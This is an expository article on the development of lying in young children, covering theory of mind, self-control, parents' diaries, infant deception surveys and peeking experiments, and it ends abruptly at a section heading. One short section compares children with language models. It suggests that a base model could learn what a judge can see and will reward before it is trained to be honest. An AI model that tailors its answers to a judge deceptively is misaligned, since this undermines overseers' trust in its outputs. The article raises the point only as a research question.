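# How young children begin to lie: theory of mind, self-control and the contrast with language models

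## What a lie is and what a child needs in order to tell one

Lying is saying something one believes false in order to give another person a false belief. Children begin to lie in the preschool years, and parents report first lies at about two and a half. By seven or eight, many children can keep to a lie while an adult asks further questions. Psychologists have studied this development since the early twentieth century, first through diaries of what children said at home and later through experiments in which a child has something to hide or a prize to win. Researchers once treated lying mainly as a moral problem. They now also study the thinking it requires, because a child who lies has to keep track of both what happened and what the listener is supposed to believe. Researchers still disagree about when lying begins, largely because they differ on what counts as a lie.

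### Definition and near misses

Definitions of lying usually start from three conditions: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to mislead. Most philosophers drop the first condition. A child who says the biscuits are all gone, believing there are two left, has lied even if someone else has just eaten them. The other two conditions are hard to establish in young children, because an observer has to infer what the child believed and intended.

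If a child says something false but believes it, the child has made a mistake rather than told a lie. Calling a block a cake is pretence, because the child knows it isn't one and doesn't mean anyone to believe it. Deception also includes acts without words, such as laying a false trail to a hidden toy. If a rival asks where a prize is and the child deliberately points to the wrong cup, the case is borderline, and some researchers score it as lying.

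The German psychologist William Stern and his wife Clara examined these distinctions in a 1909 book, using diaries they had kept on their three children since the eldest, Hilde, was born in 1900. According to *Looking back* (Lamiell, 2011), they defined lies as "consciously false assertions made for the purpose of deceiving another". They called a statement a pseudo-lie (*Scheinlüge*) if the child knew it was false but did not wish to deceive.

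Some pseudo-lies were playful fantasy, as when Hilde announced that she had bought a little bed for her doll. Others warded off something unpleasant. At two and a half, Hilde pinched her brother Günther, and when her mother later told her that she had hurt him, she protested, "No, no." The Sterns thought she meant that she did not want to hear about it. On a hilltop at age three, she claimed to see every sight her parents pointed out, including one they had made up. They similarly concluded that she was expressing a wish to see it. They also described "harmless blaming". Eva, aged three and a half, found her hiking stick broken near the cook and complained that the cook had done it. When her mother asked whether she had seen this happen, Eva, ashamed, said no, and soon afterwards she told the nanny that the stick had broken all by itself.

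These are parents' interpretations, and another observer might well have called "No, no" a denial. The Sterns also called a lie genuinely complete only if the child planned it or persisted in it. By 1909 they could not establish a single such lie in their own children, then nine, seven and five, although they granted that the children had sometimes said things they knew to be false and meant to deceive. Their clear case was another family's daughter, aged four and a half, who broke a glass and hid the pieces in the oven. When the kitchen staff came in, she pulled the pieces out, asked which of them had done it, and then claimed to have seen the culprit. Under the definition given above, the Stern children's quickly withdrawn deceptions were lies as well, so lying starts later in the same diaries if persistence is required.

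A century later, Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011), in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, reworked the idea of the pseudo-lie around attention. A mistaken child does not know that its statement is false, whereas a child who speaks on impulse may know the truth but pay it no attention because it is thinking about what it wants. Its "no" to the question "Did you peek?" may mean "I wish I hadn't peeked". Ahern and colleagues expect such answers when a question is about what is desirable, when the child need only accept or reject something the adult has said, and when the truth is not in plain view. A yes-or-no question about a past forbidden act makes such answers easy to give.

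### What one denial takes

Suppose an adult tells a child not to look at a toy and turns away. The child looks. The adult turns back and asks about it, and the child says, "I didn't look."

To say this as a lie, the child has to realise that the adult did not see. Psychologists use the term knowledge access for the understanding that one person can know a fact that another does not. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The child also has to realise that their words can make the adult believe something untrue. That takes an understanding of first-order false belief, the idea that someone can be wrong about the world.

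*The development of lying in young children* (Klafka, 2021) describes a model of lying in which a question automatically brings the truth to mind, the speaker decides to lie, and the speaker then constructs a different answer. Holding back the truth takes inhibitory control, keeping both answers in mind takes working memory, and constructing the false one takes planning. These abilities are parts of executive function, the processes people use to control their own thoughts and actions. Some psychologists list cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks, where Klafka lists planning.

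Then the adult asks, "What do you think the toy is?" A child who names the toy right away reveals that they looked, a slip known as semantic leakage. To avoid it, the child must remember what they claimed, hold back the toy's name, and work out what they would know if they had not looked. Psychologists connect this with second-order false belief, the understanding that someone can be wrong about what another person believes. The child's guess has to fit what the adult is meant to believe, which is that the child doesn't know what the toy is.

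All this describes a competent lie, but a child may need much less to answer with a bare, false "no". Klafka mentions the proposal that a child can deceive someone once it understands that the person lacks a piece of information, before it understands false beliefs at all.

### Testing for these abilities

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard false-belief test in 1983. The child hears a story in which a character leaves an object somewhere and goes away, and someone moves it before the character returns. The experimenter then asks where the character will look for it. Children who give the old location have understood that the character believes something untrue, while those who point to the real location are answering from their own knowledge.

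Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, in *It takes one to know one*, use a longer story that covers both orders of belief. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Marieke moves it to the toy box, and Kevin sees her through the window without her noticing. Later their mother moves it again, to the TV stand, while both children are out. The first-order question is where Kevin will look (the toy box). The second-order question is where Marieke thinks he will look (the drawer). Because the chocolate is in neither place, a child who reports where it is gets both questions wrong.

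Most children start to pass the first-order test between four and five and the second-order test somewhere between five and nine, though children in some samples can pass later. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested Chinese preschoolers three times. At an average age of 46 months, 10% passed a false-belief task, rising to 30% at about 51 months and 51% at 54 months. More children passed the knowledge-access task at the same ages (33%, 60% and 89%). So a child can know that an adult missed something well before they can reason aloud about the adult's mistaken belief.

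Children pass tests that require no spoken answer at much younger ages. Klafka reports an experiment in which 17-month-olds watched a thief swap a toy for another while its owner was away. The infants seemed to expect the swap to fool the owner only if the two toys looked alike. This result is open to interpretation, but it is a reason to treat "passes at four" as a fact about one kind of test.

Psychologists measure inhibitory control with two sorts of task. In a delay task, the child only has to wait. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) put a crisp under a transparent cup, told the child to wait for it, and left the room. Children held out for an average of 29 seconds out of 60 at eighteen months, and 64 seconds out of 90 at two years. In a conflict task, the child has to give one answer when another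 comes to mind more readily. In the usual example, the day–night task, the child says "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. According to Ahern and colleagues, children often get worse at this task as the trials go on, and they do not reach near-perfect scores until about six. Lying looks more like the conflict task, since the child has to say something false in place of the truth.

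### Three levels of lying

Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, divided children's lies into three levels, and most later work uses this scheme. Primary lies are the simple false denials of the youngest children. A child who tells secondary lies also tries to look honest, but a follow-up question usually exposes the lie. Tertiary lies hold up under questioning because the child keeps later answers consistent with the first one and with what the listener knows. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues give the ages for the three levels as under four, four to seven, and over seven. Yeter and colleagues say primary lies start at around two, secondary lies between three and four, and tertiary lies between six and eight. These are only starting ages, so the two accounts differ less than they appear to.

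Researchers dispute whether primary lies are attempts to deceive, and Talwar and Lee themselves left the question open. A 1999 experiment by Polak and Harris suggests that small children who deny what they did have not just forgotten it. They encouraged some children to touch a toy guitar while the experimenter was away and forbade others to. Every child with permission admitted touching it, whereas many of those who had disobeyed denied it. Ahern and colleagues reply that the prohibition also made touching undesirable, so children who were saying what they wished had happened would have given the same answers.

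Another reason to doubt that early denials are lies is that young children also answer falsely when they have nothing to hide. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues asked 163 Polish two-and-a-half-year-olds who had not looked into a forbidden box whether they had peeked. Sixty-five said yes, 60 said no and 38 gave no answer. The researchers attribute the false confessions to yes-bias, a young child's tendency to answer yes regardless of the truth, and conclude that the false denials of children who did peek are probably just as unreflective. The explanation of the confessions is convincing, but the conclusion about denials is less secure, because a child who peeks and says "no" is going against the bias, and something else must explain the answer. Still, children with no reason to lie gave false answers about as often as true ones, so one "no" from a child of this age is weak evidence of an intention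 to deceive.

### Being able to lie and being willing to

A child who peeks and then admits it may be unable to lie, or may be able to lie but prefer not to. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Evans and Lee, who tested two- and three-year-olds in 2013, favoured the first explanation and attributed the youngest children's honesty to weak executive function, not moral purity. Ahern and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that children seem to develop scruples about false statements very early.

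To measure only whether children were able to lie, Ahern and colleagues removed the reasons not to. They taught 158 Californian children aged two and a half to five and a half a game in which they won a coin by claiming to have a bird, even when their picture showed a fish. Nobody was deceived, and the experimenter praised each false claim. The questions differed in how directly they brought up the truth. When asked "Do you win?" or "Do you lose?", children under about three and a half gave the winning answer 67% of the time, which was better than chance. They scored 53% on "Do you have a bird?" and "Do you have a fish?", no better than guessing, and 35% on the open question "What do you have?" Only one of these 41 youngest children got every question right, compared with 31% of those a year older and half of the oldest group.

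Many three-year-olds therefore could not keep up a false claim even with permission and a reward. But the game was hard partly because the picture of the fish was in plain sight and the children had to switch between yes and no. A child in a peeking experiment sees no such picture and may need only one word to lie, so failing the game does not prove that the same child could not deny having peeked.

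Researchers have studied children's willingness to lie less than their ability to do so. Guo (2022), in *The Motivation Behind Early Deception*, points out that research on theory of mind and inhibitory control explains how children become able to deceive but not why they tell their first lies. Klafka suggests that some children who could conceal a misdeed choose not to because they have learned that lying is wrong or that it has consequences. Self-control may also discourage lying. A child needs it to hold back the truth, but the Sterns thought that a child with practice in self-control would also overcome the inclination to lie. Their son Günther was so honest that it worried them a little. When he was five and had hit his sister, his mother asked him to agree that he would not do it again, and he answered, in tears, "I don't know." The rise in false denials over the preschool years therefore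 reflects both growth in children's ability to lie and changes in their willingness to do so.

### The contrast with language models

Work in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, also compares children and language models by the timing of ability and moral teaching. Children make their first false denials while they still understand other minds poorly, and by then adults are already teaching them to be truthful, as Eva Stern's mother did over the hiking stick. With a language model, developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of mostly human writing. This produces a base model. Value training comes later, when developers use example answers, ratings or written principles to give the model dispositions such as honesty. Human writing contains a great many liars, examiners and people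 guessing what a judge wants to hear, so a base model may be able to represent who is judging an answer, what that judge can see and what the judge will reward before anyone has trained it to be honest. Experiments are needed to show whether base models have this ability. Whether acquiring it first makes a model any less honest in the end is a separate question.

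## What parents and observers see at home

Charles Darwin wrote the earliest account of a toddler's deceit that psychologists usually cite. *A Biographical Sketch of an Infant* (1877) draws on a diary he had kept thirty-seven years earlier about his first-born son, William. When William was two years and seven and a half months old, Darwin met him coming out of the dining room with bright eyes and an odd, affected manner. Darwin went in and found that the boy had been taking forbidden sugar. A fortnight later, William came out of the same room with his pinafore carefully rolled up, said there was nothing in it, and repeatedly ordered his father to "go away". Darwin looked anyway, found pickle juice, and called the episode "carefully planned deceit".

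William's statement about the pinafore was a lie if he meant his father to believe it. The episode comes close to meeting even the Sterns' stricter standard, since he had covered the stain beforehand and kept up the pretence. Darwin adds that nobody had ever punished William, so he could not have learned to do this by escaping punishment, although he may have learned that some things displeased his father. However, this account covers only one child and relies on his father's interpretation.

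### Lying before passing false-belief tests

By the late 1980s, many psychologists believed that a child of William's age could not intend to deceive anyone. They reasoned that deceiving people means giving them a false belief, and that children do not pass false-belief tests until about four. Newton, Reddy and Bull (2000), in *Children's everyday deception and performance on false-belief tasks*, compared the two abilities in 24 young children. They trained parents to watch for lies over six months, collected the mothers' reports by dictaphone and interview, and gave the children four false-belief tests.

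The children's test results were unrelated to how often they deceived people or in how many ways. Six children who passed all four tests told the same range of falsehoods as six who failed all four. Six children went from failing every test at the start to passing every test by the end, and their lying did not change either. Groups of six can reveal only a very large difference, so the study does not show that understanding false belief has no effect on lying. It is better evidence that children who fail every test still say false things that their mothers take for lies.

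Some of these were more elaborate than a bare "no". *Getting back to the rough ground* (Reddy, 2007) describes a girl whose father threatened to fetch a toy spider she hated. She said she didn't care, because she had been playing with it all day, but her mother had been with her and knew she had not gone near it. Another child's father was waiting for the post, and the child told him the postman had already been. When he disagreed, the child claimed to have seen the postman go past while the father was upstairs. The parents were starting to believe this when the child added that the postman had brought something "for me".

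Josef Perner, who helped devise the standard false-belief test, argued in 1991 that young children's lies are too rigid to be real deception, and that children were repeating whatever had kept them out of trouble before. The postman story doesn't fit, because the child kept adding to it under challenge and had no trouble to avoid. Other critics took implausible lies, such as blaming a teddy bear, as a sign that young children don't understand what a listener will believe. Newton found that nine of the 24 children had blamed a toy at least once, but only three had done so more than once. Eight of the nine had already passed at least two false-belief tests, so blaming a toy is poor evidence that a child doesn't understand belief.

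Newton and colleagues also studied one child in detail, Reddy's son, who was about two and a half. They reported 37 deceptions over six months and judged them too varied and too well suited to the situation to be learned formulas. In one, an aunt asked the boy where his father was, and the boy said "upstairs" without knowing. Soon afterwards they heard his father's voice at the back door, and the boy said at once, "My other daddy's upstairs." The story was ridiculous, but he made it up on the spot to protect his first answer.

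Thirty-seven deceptions in six months is between one and two a week. The boy's mother witnessed some of them and was also an author of the study. A parent is more likely to notice and write down an inventive lie than a denial the child has repeated all week. If repeated denials went unrecorded, the collection would look more varied than the child's actual lying, and variety is the main evidence against Perner.

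Wilson, Smith and Ross (2003) relied less on parents' memories. They videotaped families at home, with two siblings and at least one parent present, and counted the lies. Of the two-year-olds, 65% lied at least once, as did 94% of the four-year-olds. The children most often lied to hide something they had done wrong. According to Reddy, simple denials became more common with age, and the researchers found only two implausible lies, both told by four-year-olds. The lies did not usually succeed, which weakens the explanation that children repeat lies because they work but does not rule it out, since occasional success can keep a habit going.

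Popular articles often turn home observations into hourly rates, which should be read with caution. Kennedy-Moore (2015), in *Why Kids Lie and What to Do About It*, says that four-year-olds lie every two hours and six-year-olds every hour. The Week's *Why all kids are liars* gives the same figure for age four but says six-year-olds lie every hour and a half.

### Deception before speech

Reddy also looked for deception in infants too young to lie in words. She used a definition from Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, who study deception in apes and monkeys. By their definition, an animal deceives tactically when it uses an ordinary act in a way likely to mislead another animal, to the deceiver's advantage. An observer can apply this definition without knowing whether the animal understands beliefs.

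Reddy adjusted the definition for infants. She accepted misunderstandings that were momentary or only possible, because parents are hard to fool for long. She counted attention and amusement as advantages, alongside getting away with something. She also required that the infant use the same act sincerely at other times, and she excluded tricks that had become part of a regular game. Most of her examples came from two earlier studies of teasing and play, one of infants aged 7 to 12 months and the other of children aged 8 to 24 months. Neither study had asked parents about deception, so the researchers had not prompted them to look for it.

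Some infants hid what they were doing. An eight-month-old boy who loved closing the living-room curtain usually waited until his mother had gone into the kitchen, then looked over his shoulder as he headed for the curtain. An eleven-month-old girl held her mother's gaze while she slipped unwanted toast under her arm and threw it behind her. Another eleven-month-old kept reaching for the soil of a rubber plant, and whenever his mother said no, he turned the reach into a wave.

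Other infants used a familiar signal falsely. One mother secretly watched her eight-month-old daughter at night. The baby cried without tears for about thirty seconds, stopped to listen for footsteps, and started again. From about nine months, infants held out an object and snatched it back when someone reached for it. At eleven months, a girl called Anna, who already knew the right names for her parents, pointed at her mother and said "Daddy". She kept insisting until a cheeky look gave her away.

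These cases are not equally convincing. The night-time crying might be a way of calling her mother. It is deceptive only if the baby meant to suggest distress she did not feel. Darwin noticed that his son soon learned to cry on purpose to show that he wanted something, but did not call this deceit. The offers and withdrawals look more like jokes. *Just kidding*, a review of playful teasing, notes that infants typically look and smile at the other person as they tease, and rarely repeat an act that causes distress. Someone trying to deceive would have reason to hide the smile. Reddy excludes openly provocative behaviour and counts teasing as deception only when the infant disguises something about the act.

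The curtain and the toast are better candidates, because both infants seemed to want to go unnoticed. But Reddy had only two infants who distracted someone by holding their gaze, and only one who turned a forbidden reach into a wave. Her examples suggest that some babies do these things before their first birthday, though they cannot show how many do.

### The Early Deception Survey

Hoicka, Prouten and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Deception Survey (EDS)*, tried to answer that question by asking parents about a fixed list of behaviours. Froese, Eaton and Glenwright (2011) had used a similar questionnaire in *Parent reported child deception*. They asked 179 parents about the lies their children told and built a nine-item score that rose with age. The newer survey also covers deception without words and draws on research into how animals deceive.

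The survey's authors carried out five studies:

- In Study 1, 130 parents described 16 types of deception in children under 47 months. The earliest report concerned a child of eight months. Deception was frequent, and parents typically reported an instance from within the previous day.
- Studies 2 and 3, with 167 and 382 participants, tested the 16-item questionnaire on children aged 10 to 47 months. The items hung together well enough to measure a single tendency, which justifies adding them into one score.
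- Study 4 compared scores with laboratory deception tasks in 85 children and found no relation.
- Study 5 compared scores with the Early Social Cognition Inventory, a questionnaire about how well young children understand and interact with other people. The two scores were related when parents completed both (610 participants), but deception scores did not predict later scores on the inventory (203 participants). Deception scores were themselves stable over time.

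In Study 1, children understood more deception if their parents deceived them more. They also understood and practised more deception if their parents encouraged it, although most parents said they did not encourage it. These findings may mean that children learn deception at home, or that some parents are more willing than others to describe their own or their child's behaviour as deceptive.

The University of Bristol's press release about the survey, *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception even before their first birthday*, gives examples for two ages.

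| From about two | By about three |
|---|---|
| Pretending not to hear "time to tidy up" | Exaggerating, such as "I ate all my peas" after eating a quarter of them |
| Hiding things from other people | Understating |
| Shaking the head to deny eating chocolate | Inventing a story, such as "a ghost ate the chocolate" |
| Looking in a forbidden bag when nobody seems to be watching | Pretending not to know, see or understand |
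| Claiming to need the toilet to avoid tidying up | Complaining that a sibling hit them, but leaving out that they hit first |
| | Distracting someone with "Look over there!" |

Most of the behaviours in the first column need only an action or a few words, while those in the second tend to need more language and a better idea of what the other person knows. Some of the ages differ from Reddy's because the acts are different. The eleven-month-old Reddy describes distracted her mother by holding her gaze at close range. The three-year-old who says "Look over there!" has to direct someone's attention elsewhere, and Reddy also found that this kind of distraction came later than holding a gaze.

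From their sample, Hoicka and colleagues predicted that a quarter of children engage in at least one type of deception by 10 months, half by 16 months, three quarters by 24 months and 97.5% by 38 months. The Bristol press release instead said that a quarter of children start to understand deception by 10 months and half by 17 months. PhillyVoice's *Babies understand deceit as early as 8 months old* (2026) also described the figures as measuring understanding. Nautilus, in *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday* (2026), gave the same ages as the press release but, like the paper, said that the children were deceiving people.

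A baby counts as soon as a parent reports one behaviour from a list of 16, and many of those behaviours need no words, so the results don't mean that a quarter of ten-month-olds lie. A long list also gives parents many chances to be wrong. If parents mistakenly credited a child with each type only 2% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, about 28% of children who had never deceived anyone would be credited with at least one type. Parents' mistakes probably cluster, which would lower the figure, and nobody knows the true error rate. But the example shows why the percentage at 10 months is much less reliable than the one at 38 months, when most children are talking and parents have far more behaviour to judge from.

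### How far to trust parents' reports

Two parents of the same child gave very similar answers (N = 28), which suggests that they weren't ticking boxes at random. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they interpreted the child's behavior correctly, because parents who live together watch the same child, tell each other the same stories and may share the same mistaken idea of what the child intended.

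Parents and early-years educators agreed poorly about the same child (N = 10). Educators see the child in another setting, while also watching other children, and the child may behave differently there. Ten cases are too few to tell whether parents overreported, educators underreported or the child acted differently in the two settings. A larger comparison would be useful because educators are the only informants in the survey who do not live with the child.

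The lack of correlation with laboratory tasks is a more serious problem. A study of 85 children would probably detect even a moderate correlation, so these scores and tasks are probably not strongly correlated. But toddlers behave erratically in laboratories, and a task that gives a different result each time cannot correlate well with anything. The result therefore counts against treating the survey and the tasks as measures of the same ability, but it does not show which one is responsible for the mismatch.

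The agreement with the Early Social Cognition Inventory gives less support than it seems to, because parents fill in that questionnaire too. A parent who sees their baby as thoughtful and knowing will tend to give high scores on both. Younger and less educated parents also reported more deception. The researchers checked whether groups of parents answered particular items differently and found only one difference, so no single question seems to explain the gap. But this check is not designed to detect parents who are slightly more inclined to say yes to every item.

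The survey is therefore a consistent record of what parents think their children do, but it has not yet been shown to match what an independent observer would see.

### Two ways to read the evidence

Researchers could accept every home report as an accurate description of behaviour and still disagree about whether the child meant to deceive. On a rich reading, early deception is real and laboratories miss much of it. A toddler in a laboratory faces a stranger and a rule about a toy that does not matter much, whereas at home the child wants the chocolate and knows the parent well. This might help explain why rates of lying are lower in laboratories than at home. Kang Lee, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, says that only about a quarter of two-year-olds lie in experiments. However, the gap exists partly because a child at home can lie at any time during an observer's visit, while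 a child in an experiment may be asked only one question.

Children may also avoid lying in experiments for moral reasons. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission to* describes a recent study in which children lied less after an experimenter told them they were allowed to.

Parents may be seeing an intent to deceive in behaviour that children have simply learned because it tends to work. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging behaviour in wild mice, explains the psychologist Robert Mitchell's distinction between misleading acts that an animal has learned through rewards and acts that it performs in order to deceive. An animal can do the first kind on purpose without intending to mislead anyone. A toddler who says "no" because it has ended awkward conversations before would be an example of the first kind. *Theory of mind* similarly accepts that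 young children may lie but denies that they plan real deceits.

If the rich reading is right, children should take account of what the other person has seen, change their story when someone challenges it, and invent new deceptions for new situations. Laboratory results should also come closer to home reports as experiments become more like home life. If the lean reading is right, children should repeat a few familiar tricks, even when they cannot succeed. They should also become much more selective about when to deceive as they come to understand false belief, at around age four.

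Each reading has some support. The postman story and the "other daddy" are hard to explain as repeated tricks, and if Darwin was right about the rolled pinafore, at least one two-year-old planned ahead. But The Week also describes three-year-olds who say "I didn't hit my sister" to a parent who watched them do it, which fits the lean reading well. Ahern and colleagues note that false denials in experiments rise between the ages of three and four. That fits the lean reading too, although children could also be getting better at something they had already been trying to do.

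A third position credits infants with more than the lean reading does, but not with understanding beliefs. *Playing with Expectations*, an article on how humour develops, argues that infants are skilled at communicating and adapting to other people, but that no evidence shows they can represent what others believe. Reddy's explanation is similar. She thinks that when infants mislead someone, they see and feel that person's surprise, and that this draws them into doing it again in more complicated ways. Newton and colleagues also suggest that children may learn to lie the same way they learn to speak, by needing to.

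This third position fits the home evidence best. It explains why deception appears early and varies so much, without requiring an eight-month-old to have an ability that most children cannot show on a spoken test until age four. It also allows for a real change later, when children begin to work out what a particular listener will believe.

To find out when that change happens, researchers would need to compare the same child's answers when the parent saw the misdeed and when the parent did not. Home records are poorly suited to this. Parents can report only the lies they notice, and they often notice a lie because they already know the truth or the child told it clumsily. The records miss successful lies, so they make young children look less skilful than they are. Parents also mistake muddled answers for lies, because they know what happened and assume the child had it in mind. An experimenter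 who films a child alone with a forbidden toy knows what the child did, and can ask about it while the child still thinks nobody saw.

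## Experiments in which a child peeks and is asked about it

Psychologists usually measure lying in young children with the peeking test, also called the temptation-resistance paradigm. An experimenter tells a child not to look at a toy, leaves the child unwatched except by a hidden camera, and then asks whether the child looked. Nobody mentions lying, and the child decides what to say.

### How the test works

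Details vary, but most versions are guessing games with the same steps:

1. The child sits with its back to a table. The experimenter puts a toy on the table, plays a sound that goes with it, such as quacking for a duck, and asks the child to guess what it is. The child usually wins a round or two.
2. The experimenter puts down another toy but plays a sound that has nothing to do with it, so the child can't identify the toy without looking.
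3. She says she has to fetch something, tells the child not to turn round, and leaves or turns her back, often for about a minute.
4. She comes back, covers the toy, and asks whether the child peeked.
5. She asks what the toy is, to check for semantic leakage.

Researchers normally give the lying rate as a share of the children who peeked, because a child who obeyed has no misdeed to deny. In a much-cited 1989 version, Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan told 33 three-year-olds not to look, and 29 looked. Eleven of those 29 (38%) denied it, or a third of all the children tested. Boys confessed more often than girls. Other peekers would not answer at all, so researchers have to decide how to count them, and in one later experiment that decision changed the result a good deal.

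### Children of three and over

Older children who peek are more likely to deny it. Drawing on an earlier review, Białecka-Pikul and colleagues report that among children who peeked, 20–30% of two-year-olds, about 50–60% of four-year-olds and more than 80% of those over five deny having looked.

Talwar and Lee found a similar pattern in 2002. Among the children who peeked, 36% of three-year-olds and most four- to seven-year-olds lied. When they repeated the test for their 2008 paper with children aged three to eight, most again peeked and then lied. The parenting website Artful Parent puts that sample at 150 children, 82% of whom peeked. Averaging over such a wide age range makes it hard to tell when lying begins.

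In *When All Signs Point to You*, Evans, Xu and Lee (2011) tested 247 Chinese children aged three to five with a cup instead of a toy. Lifting the cup left physical evidence, so the researchers could see whether a child's lie fitted the evidence.

A rate for "three-year-olds" combines children who have just turned three with children who are nearly four, and these groups behave very differently.

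### Two-year-olds

Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, tested 65 children aged 25 to 48 months. Children this young may be unwilling to stay alone in a room, so the experimenter stayed. She went to a corner in front of the child and rummaged in a bin with her back turned. After a minute she shut the bin loudly and stood up, which warned the child that she was about to turn round. Then she covered the toy with a cloth and asked whether the child had turned and peeked while she was getting a storybook.

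Fifty-two children (80%) had peeked. When the experimenter stood up, 45 of them turned away from the toy again, which Evans and Lee took as a sign that they understood the rule. They may well have understood it, but a bin had also just banged shut in front of them, and small children turn towards a noise. At least 24 of the 45 later confessed, so turning away did not mean that a child was determined to hide anything.

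Of the children who peeked, 21 (40%) denied it. About a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked denied it, and the rate was no higher than a third in any group younger than 43 months. But of the 16 children aged 43 to 48 months, ten peeked, and nine of those ten denied it.

The title of Jarrett's (2013) summary for the British Psychological Society, *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, is therefore slightly misleading. Most three-year-old peekers in the experiment did lie, but the children approaching four account for that majority. Those who had only recently turned three lied about as often as the two-year-olds. The increase near age four also rests on just ten children, who may not have been typical of their age. Six of the 16 oldest children did not peek, compared with seven of the other 49, so the oldest peekers were a smaller share of their age group and perhaps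 its less obedient members.

Evans and Lee also measured self-control with a conflict task, in which children had to point to small pictures of fruit while ignoring bigger ones, and a delay task, in which they had to wait for a gift. After the researchers controlled for age, children who did well on the conflict task were more likely to lie, but success at waiting did not predict lying. This fits the idea that lying takes the kind of inhibitory control that conflict tasks measure.

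It could also be explained by yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. A peeker who says "yes" out of this bias gives the same answer as one who is confessing, so some of the two-year-olds may not have been confessing. If it takes inhibitory control to overcome the bias, children who are good at conflict tasks will say "no" more often, whether or not they mean to deceive. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite research linking a strong yes-bias to weak inhibitory control in four-year-olds. Questioning children who did not peek, for whom "no" is the truth, would help test this explanation, but Evans and Lee had only 13 such children and said this was too few.

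For a doctoral thesis, *The Development of Lie-telling* (2015), Williams tested 65 children aged two and a half to three and a half, and published the experiment with colleagues in 2017. Fifty-eight children peeked, and 17 of them (29%) lied. The liars did better than the truthful peekers on a planning task and on a whispering task, which measures inhibitory control. They were also better at distinguishing truths from lies in the experimenter's examples, but no better on tests of theory of mind.

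The liars' skill at recognising lies makes it more likely that some of them knew they were lying. But a child with more advanced language would probably do better at several of these tasks, and might also be more willing to contradict an adult. In another 2017 experiment, Karissa Leduc and colleagues found the same link between whispering and lying in children of about three. Only seven of Williams's children and four of Leduc's resisted peeking. Across the three experiments, 173 children peeked and 24 did not.

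### A challenge from Poland

Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested 252 Polish children aged two and a half, and most of them obeyed. This gave the researchers 163 non-peekers.

| Age | Researchers | Children who peeked | Liars as a share of peekers | Liars as a share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | Białecka-Pikul and colleagues | 89 of 252 | 27% | 10% |
| 25 to 42 months | Evans and Lee | 42 of 49 | 29% | 24% |
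| 2½ to 3½ years | Williams | 58 of 65 | 29% | 26% |
| 3 years | Lewis and colleagues | 29 of 33 | 38% | 33% |
| 43 to 48 months | Evans and Lee | 10 of 16 | 90% | 56% |

The Polish rate among peekers looks much like the others, but 40% of the non-peekers falsely confessed, which casts doubt on what it means.

Among children who answered yes or no, those who had not peeked gave false answers more often than those who had. Of the 37 peekers who answered this way, 12 (32%) falsely said no. Of the 125 non-peekers who did, 65 (52%) falsely said yes.

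If children of this age answered without regard to what had happened, about 48% of the peekers would have said "no", the same share as among the non-peekers. That would be about 18 children, but only 12 (32%) said "no", so there are no extra denials that only a wish to deceive could explain. The gap between 32% and 48% is also small enough to arise by chance about one time in ten. A false "no" from a two-and-a-half-year-old is therefore weak evidence that the child intends to deceive.

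But the same numbers are also consistent with a good deal of lying. Suppose about half the children say "yes" to any question and the rest pay attention to what is asked. The attentive non-peekers would truthfully say "no", which gives the observed 48%. Among the peekers, only the attentive children would say "no", and about two thirds of them would have to have done so, falsely. So whether the denials look like random answers or lies depends on whether inattentive children guess or always say "yes".

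As a check in their bird-and-fish game, Ahern and colleagues asked children looking at a picture of a fish or a bird, "Do you have a cow?" Children aged between two years seven months and three years six months correctly said no only 48% of the time. Their scores were more spread out than guessing would produce, which suggests that some children repeatedly said yes while others kept getting it right. That favours a real yes-bias over guessing, so more of children's denials may be deliberate than Białecka-Pikul and colleagues allow.

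The wording of the question in the Polish study may have caused some of the false confessions. The experimenter hid each toy in a box with slots in its sides. In the first two rounds, with a dog and a cat, she let the children look through the slots or lift the box. In the third round she told them not to peek or touch the box, searched a cupboard for 30 seconds, and then asked only, "Did you peek?" A child who had looked at the dog and the cat could truthfully say yes without having peeked in the third round. Evans and Lee avoided this problem by asking about the time when the experimenter was fetching the book.

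### Counting the liars

The 27% figure also depends on two decisions by the researchers. The experimenter did not question 28 of the 89 peekers, because they had left the bear where both they and she could see it. The researchers still counted these children in the total, as though they would not have lied. Without them, the lying rate rises to 39%.

Unfortunately, nobody asked those 28 children whether they had peeked. A child who says "no" with the bear in plain view either is not trying to mislead anyone or has not taken into account what the adult can see. If these children had denied peeking as often as those whose bear was still hidden, that would have been strong evidence that denials at this age are not meant to deceive.

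The other decision was how to classify the 24 peekers who gave no answer to "Did you peek?" The researchers used their answers to the next question, "What was inside the box?" They counted the six who said it was a bear as truthful, and the twelve who named something else or said they did not know as liars. As a result, 12 of the 24 children coded as liars had never denied peeking.

This coding assumes that a child who peeked and does not say "bear" is hiding something. But only eight of the 23 confessors who answered the second question (35%) named the bear, though they had already admitted looking and had little reason to conceal the toy. Six of the 18 silent children who answered it (33%) also named the bear, so the silent children were probably not concealing any more than the confessors were. Perhaps they had not seen the bear properly through the slot, or could not come up with the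 word.

The same children can therefore produce very different lying rates:

| Children counted as liars | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 coded as liars | All 252 children | 10% |
| 24 coded as liars | 89 peekers | 27% |
| 24 coded as liars | 61 peekers whom the experimenter questioned | 39% |
| 12 who said "no" | 61 peekers whom the experimenter questioned | 20% |
| 12 who said "no" | 37 peekers who said yes or no | 32% |

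The last row is the easiest to interpret because it includes only spoken answers to the question about peeking. But it leaves out children who stayed silent, and some of them may have done so to avoid confessing.

### Self-control and who peeks

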